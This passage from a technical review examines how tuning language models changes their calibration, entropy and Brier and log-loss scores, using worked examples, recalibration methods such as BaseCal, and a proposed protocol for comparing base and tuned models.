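The term a(1 − a) is the uncertainty, which is the score a model would get by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. The next term, resolution, lowers the score and grows as the groups' accuracies differ more. The last term, reliability, is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Despite the name, a lower value is better. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that researchers now often call this term calibration loss.

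Suppose a model called Base and two tuned versions of it, Learned and Sharpened, each answer the same 1,000 four-option questions and get 600 right. Base assigns its chosen option a probability of 0.6 on every question. Learned assigns 0.9 on 500 questions and gets 450 of them right, and it assigns 0.3 on the other 500 and gets 150 right. Sharpened assigns 0.9 on all 1,000. Each model divides the remaining probability evenly among the other three options.

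| Model | Average entropy | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.11 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Learned | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Sharpened | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Entropy falls in both tuned models, but only Learned's confidence now indicates which questions the model is likely to get right. Its score improves by 0.09. Sharpened's confidence is no more informative than Base's, and its score worsens by 0.09 because that confidence is 30 points too high.

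Calibration alone is a poor goal, because a calibrated model can still know very little. Xiao and colleagues cut the calibration error of their tuned models from 14–20% to 2–7% by training them further on questions with known answers. That training can teach facts as well as reduce overconfidence, so the lower error does not show how much the models learned and how much less overconfident they became.

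Changes in accuracy complicate the comparison. A model that is right on 80% of questions and 80% confident on every one has a Brier score of 0.16, because its higher accuracy lowers the uncertainty term. Its extra confidence is justified, even though its resolution is zero. Researchers can avoid this problem on multiple-choice questions by scoring the probabilities of all the options. The outcome is then which option is correct, so uncertainty depends only on the answer key, and gains in accuracy count as resolution.

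Small groups inflate the resolution and reliability terms. If a researcher sorts 1,000 questions into 20 groups of 50, chance differences in accuracy add about 0.005 to each term. This error doesn't matter here, but it could hide a small effect of tuning.

### Recalibrating on held-out questions

The same split exists for the logarithmic score, and *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives it for every proper score. Berta and colleagues turn it into a practical test by defining calibration error as the amount by which the best possible adjustment of a model's probabilities would reduce its loss. The loss that remains after the adjustment is refinement error, which measures missing information. Researchers estimate both errors by fitting an adjustment on some questions and applying it to others, because using the same questions for both steps would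 make the adjusted model look better than it is.

We assume that when one of the three example models picks a wrong option, the right answer is equally likely to be any of the other three options. The models then have the following log losses.

| Model | Log loss | After recalibration | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Learned | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Sharpened | 1.42 | 1.11 | 0.31 |

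The held-out questions would show that Sharpened's 0.9 should be 0.6. Correcting it removes the 0.31 of loss caused by miscalibration and leaves Sharpened with the same loss as Base, which is still 0.20 higher than Learned's.

A temperature of about 2.2 would make this correction by lowering Sharpened's 0.9 to 0.6. But no temperature could turn Sharpened into Learned. Sharpened produces the same set of probabilities on every question, so any adjustment that uses only those probabilities changes all 1,000 answers alike. Giving 0.9 to some answers and 0.3 to others requires information about which questions are easier, which changing the temperature doesn't provide.

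Tuning can also remove such information from the samples. If further tuning makes Learned give its chosen option in every sample, its confidence becomes 1 on every question and its Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.40. Recalibration can lower the score only to 0.24, because the samples no longer show which 500 questions were easier. The model's token probabilities or stated confidence might still show which ones were, so each of these signals needs its own test.

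*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) provides a real example from nine reasoning models and five sets of questions. The researchers used the average token probability of each reply as its confidence and recalibrated it without an answer key, based on whether pairs of replies agreed. They also tried measuring confidence as the share of 100 further samples that agreed with the reply.

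| Confidence measure | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, recalibrated | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

Recalibration made token probabilities slightly better calibrated than agreement, but their Brier score remained worse because they were still poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

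*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by fitting a temperature to tuned models using answers labelled as right or wrong. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the Brier score fell from 0.39 to 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.48 to 0.19 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.37 to 0.18 for OLMo-2 7B. Miscalibration therefore made up more than half of each model's original score.

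A single temperature does not always remove all the miscalibration. On MMLU, it left Qwen2.5-7B with a calibration error of 0.23, so some of the remaining loss came from miscalibration rather than missing information. For example, a single temperature cannot correct a model that is overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. A more flexible adjustment could, but it needs more labelled questions to fit.

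Charpentier and Fernandes Machado divide the remaining loss into two parts: loss from information in the question that the model's confidence does not reflect, and loss from chance, which would remain even if the model used the question perfectly.

Calibration and refinement can also move in opposite directions during training. Berta and colleagues found that an image classifier's calibration error and refinement error reached their lowest points at different times. A tuned model may therefore become better at recognizing its likely mistakes while also becoming more overconfident.

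### Which answers disappeared

Scores show whether a narrower distribution is justified, but they don't show which answers the model stopped giving. For that, Huang and colleagues split the entropy on a question by whether the answers are right:

H = h(ρ) + ρH₊ + (1 − ρ)H₋.

Here ρ is the probability that a sample is right, and h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong, −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ). H₊ is the entropy among right answers, and H₋ is the entropy among wrong ones. For the model that answers Paris, Lyon and Nice with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.61, 0 and 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.19, which add up to 0.80.

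The right-or-wrong part falls whenever ρ moves away from one half, in either direction. It drops from 0.61 to 0.33 if ρ rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and also if ρ falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The drop is harmful when it comes from a falling ρ, as it does with Sharpened. On the 400 questions Sharpened gets wrong, its probability of sampling the right option is only 3%, compared with 13% for Base.

A fall in H₊ means that the model gives fewer of the valid answers, such as only camels when someone asks for a desert animal. This loss of variety doesn't indicate whether the model has learned the answers. A fall in H₋ means that errors are concentrating on fewer wrong answers, a concentration the collision index also measures. The model may have eliminated implausible answers, or it may be repeating one mistake.

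Total entropy can also fall when neither H₊ nor H₋ changes. Suppose a question has one right answer, and H₋ stays at 1.5 while ρ rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The total drops from 1.57 to 1.06, mostly because the model makes fewer errors, which reduces the weight on H₋.

Huang and colleagues measured the entropy of right and wrong replies separately while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. Wrong replies usually had several times the entropy of right ones, so greater accuracy alone would lower overall entropy. They suggest that this partly explains why other researchers found entropy falling almost in step with rising accuracy. But they computed entropy over whole replies without grouping them by answer, so their figures include differences in wording and solution steps.

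### Entropy calibration

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy with its log loss on human text. Entropy is the average of −ln p over text the model generates, where p is the probability the model assigns to that text. Log loss is the same average over human text. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal, so that its loss on human text is what its own probabilities imply.

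The same comparison works on the three example models, with correct options in place of human text. Base's entropy and log loss are both 1.11, and Learned's are both 0.91. Sharpened's log loss is 1.42, well above its entropy of 0.43, so we can tell it is overconfident without sorting the questions into groups. But the test compares only averages, so overconfidence on some questions could cancel out underconfidence on others.

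Cao and colleagues had base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems. The models' entropy was too high, and increasingly so as the text got longer. They attribute this to models occasionally sampling an odd token, which stays in the text and makes further odd tokens more likely. Larger models were moderately better on code but hardly better on the Wikipedia passages and stories.

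Lowering the temperature or tuning on instructions reduced entropy but raised log loss. The largest tuned Qwen2.5 models ended up with too little entropy, although the effect of size was not consistent across model families. After tuning, these models gave less probability to what people had written. If tuning had narrowed their predictions by improving them, log loss would have fallen.

This is weak evidence about factual questions. Developers don't tune chat models to continue Wikipedia articles, so the higher loss there may come from a change of style. The entropy of a long passage also depends heavily on wording. Cao and colleagues prove that the trade-off can be avoided in principle by adjusting each token's probability according to how varied the text after it would be. Their method assumes an accurate predictor of that variety and is too slow to use.

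### The base model as a reference point

Base models are usually well calibrated when they answer questions directly, so researchers have used them as a reference for the tuned versions. Cao and colleagues' results are a reason to limit this comparison to short answers, since base models vary too much in long text.

BaseCal, a method from Tan and colleagues, gives the tuned model's answer to its base model and uses the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens as the measure of confidence. It needs no answer key, and across five datasets and three model families it reduced calibration error by an average of 43% compared with the best other methods that don't need one. The table shows Brier scores for the tuned models' answers under three measures of confidence.

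| Tuned model and questions | Its own confidence | Its own, after fitting a temperature | Base model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.209 | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 0.388 | 0.174 | 0.235 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.312 | 0.185 | 0.179 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.484 | 0.194 | 0.271 |
| OLMo-2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.247 | 0.194 | 0.195 |
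| OLMo-2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.374 | 0.183 | 0.231 |

All three measures apply to the same answers, so the uncertainty term is the same within each row and any difference comes from reliability or resolution. On TriviaQA, the base model's confidence was about as good as the tuned model's recalibrated confidence, so tuning had evidently exaggerated the probabilities there without removing much information.

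On MMLU, by contrast, Llama's base model confidence and the tuned model's recalibrated confidence were both well calibrated, with errors of 0.04 and 0.03, but the base model's Brier score was 0.055 lower. Most of that gap must come from a difference in resolution, which suggests that the tuned model's token probabilities had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

On Natural Questions, the base models were poor references, with calibration errors between 0.23 and 0.32. Averaging token probabilities may contribute to these errors, because the average can overstate the probability of the answer. If the two tokens of a name have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, the average is 0.75, but the probability of the whole name is 0.50.

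Tan and colleagues also measured OLMo-2's calibration on TriviaQA after different stages of tuning, and it was worse than the base model's after each one. But in the earlier comparison of Mistral 7B versions, most of the harm appeared after DPO.

A second version of BaseCal trains a linear map from the tuned model's last-layer activations to the base model's, then passes the mapped activations through the base model's output layer to compute confidence. This still reduced calibration error by 35% on average, so the tuned models' activations must have retained a calibrated signal that their own probabilities did not reflect.

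Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion from a different experiment. They prompted base models to state high or low confidence, then subtracted the average activations for low-confidence statements from those for high-confidence ones. Adding or subtracting multiples of this difference in the tuned models' activations changed the confidence those models stated. For Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered average stated confidence from 88% to 39% or raised it to 99%. Miao and Ungar suggest that tuned models may be overconfident because they fail to express a signal they still have.

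Miao and Ungar's transfer experiment is weaker evidence than BaseCal that a tuned model still has information about its accuracy. In the Qwen base model, they found that the activation direction that tracked accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that tracked stated confidence. The survival of the stated-confidence direction after tuning therefore shows that researchers can still change the confidence the model states, but not that the model still has the accuracy information.

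Base models do not work well as references for reasoning models. Zollo and colleagues had base versions of five Qwen3 models score the tuned models' replies, using either the final answer's tokens or the whole reply. Averaged over five datasets, the AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51 for final answers and between 0.34 and 0.43 for whole replies. The whole-reply scores were below chance (0.5) because the base models tended to give wrong replies higher probabilities than right ones. Agreement among the tuned model's samples had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.85.

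This does not contradict the BaseCal results, which came from models that weren't trained to write long chains of reasoning. Zollo and colleagues suggest that such chains differ too much from what the base model learned to predict, and that the tuned model can solve problems the base model cannot. Agreement among samples is a better signal for reasoning models, but they warn that it fails when a model repeats the same mistake.

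### How many samples are enough

Ten identical answers are weaker evidence of certainty than they look. A model that gives an answer with probability 0.74 will give it ten times in a row about 5% of the time. So at the usual 95% confidence level, ten identical answers don't rule out that the model would answer differently one time in four.

| Identical samples | Lowest probability still plausible |
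|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 300 | 0.99 |

Too few samples can also make a calibrated model look overconfident. Base gives its chosen option 60% of the time on every question. In ten samples, that option would appear at least eight times on about 17% of questions by chance. A researcher who grouped questions by how often the samples agreed would find that answers with at least 80% agreement were right only 60% of the time.

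Zollo and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing one answer and then estimating its probability from separate samples, so the draw that selected the answer does not count towards the estimate. They also show that two samples per question can be enough if researchers pool many questions. Whether a pair agrees is a noisy measure for one question, but over 1,000 questions it gives the average rate of agreement to within about three percentage points. Researchers can't tell from pairs which questions a model always answers the same way.

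### A combined protocol

Researchers could combine these measurements to test one base model and its tuned version. Each part has a precedent.

| Part of the test | What it would reveal | Closest existing work |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions before and after tuning | Changes in reliability and resolution | Nakkiran, Sanz-Guerrero and Proskurina, each with colleagues, compared calibration in matched models |
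| Requests with known odds | Narrowing that knowledge cannot justify | Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned models |
| Stated and sampled distributions | Information that the samples no longer express | Jang and colleagues on known odds, Dai and colleagues on real events |
| Shuffled options | Agreement that depends on position | Ding, with tuned models only |
| Many samples per question | Near-certainty, as opposed to a run of luck | Zollo and colleagues drew 100 per question |

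The factual questions would provide the main result. A justified fall in entropy should come with higher accuracy or resolution and no rise in calibration error. If recalibrating the tuned model only brings its loss back to the base model's, the extra confidence was unjustified. If its loss stays above the base model's even after a flexible adjustment, tuning has also removed information from the signal being tested. Sampling should be at temperature 1 with no tokens discarded.

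The requests with known odds are a control. If tuning narrows the model's answers about coins as well as its answers about facts, it has made the model more inclined to commit to one answer in general. This doesn't show how much of the narrowing on facts was unjustified.

Stated distributions help show whether information missing from a model's samples is still available elsewhere. If Sharpened, when asked for probabilities, outputs 0.9 on the questions it usually gets right and 0.3 on the others, it would still have the information Learned had, and a user could get it by asking. If it outputs 0.9 on every question, the information is missing from both its samples and its stated probabilities, although a probe might still find it in the activations.

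Shuffling the answer options matters most when a model looks certain. A model that always picks option A has zero entropy in any single order. If researchers use four orders, with each answer appearing once in each position, the model's pooled samples are split evenly among the four answers and the entropy is 1.39 nats, the maximum for four options. With 25 samples per order, 1,000 questions and two models, the test would take 200,000 replies. Researchers would need to clarify ambiguous questions first.

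Dixon has come closest to such a combination. In simulated tasks with exactly known probabilities, he fitted an adjustment on some cases and tested it on others. He also found that the probabilities of the models' answers were more informative than the confidence the models printed. Rewording the evidence changed these probabilities little, but reordering it did affect them. Dixon treated each model's training as fixed, so his experiments don't show what tuning changed.

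Researchers have run the parts of this test separately, but apparently never all on the same pair of models. Nobody seems to have used known odds as a control for a change in factual confidence. Outsiders could run the full test only on models whose developers have released the base version, which excludes the leading commercial models.
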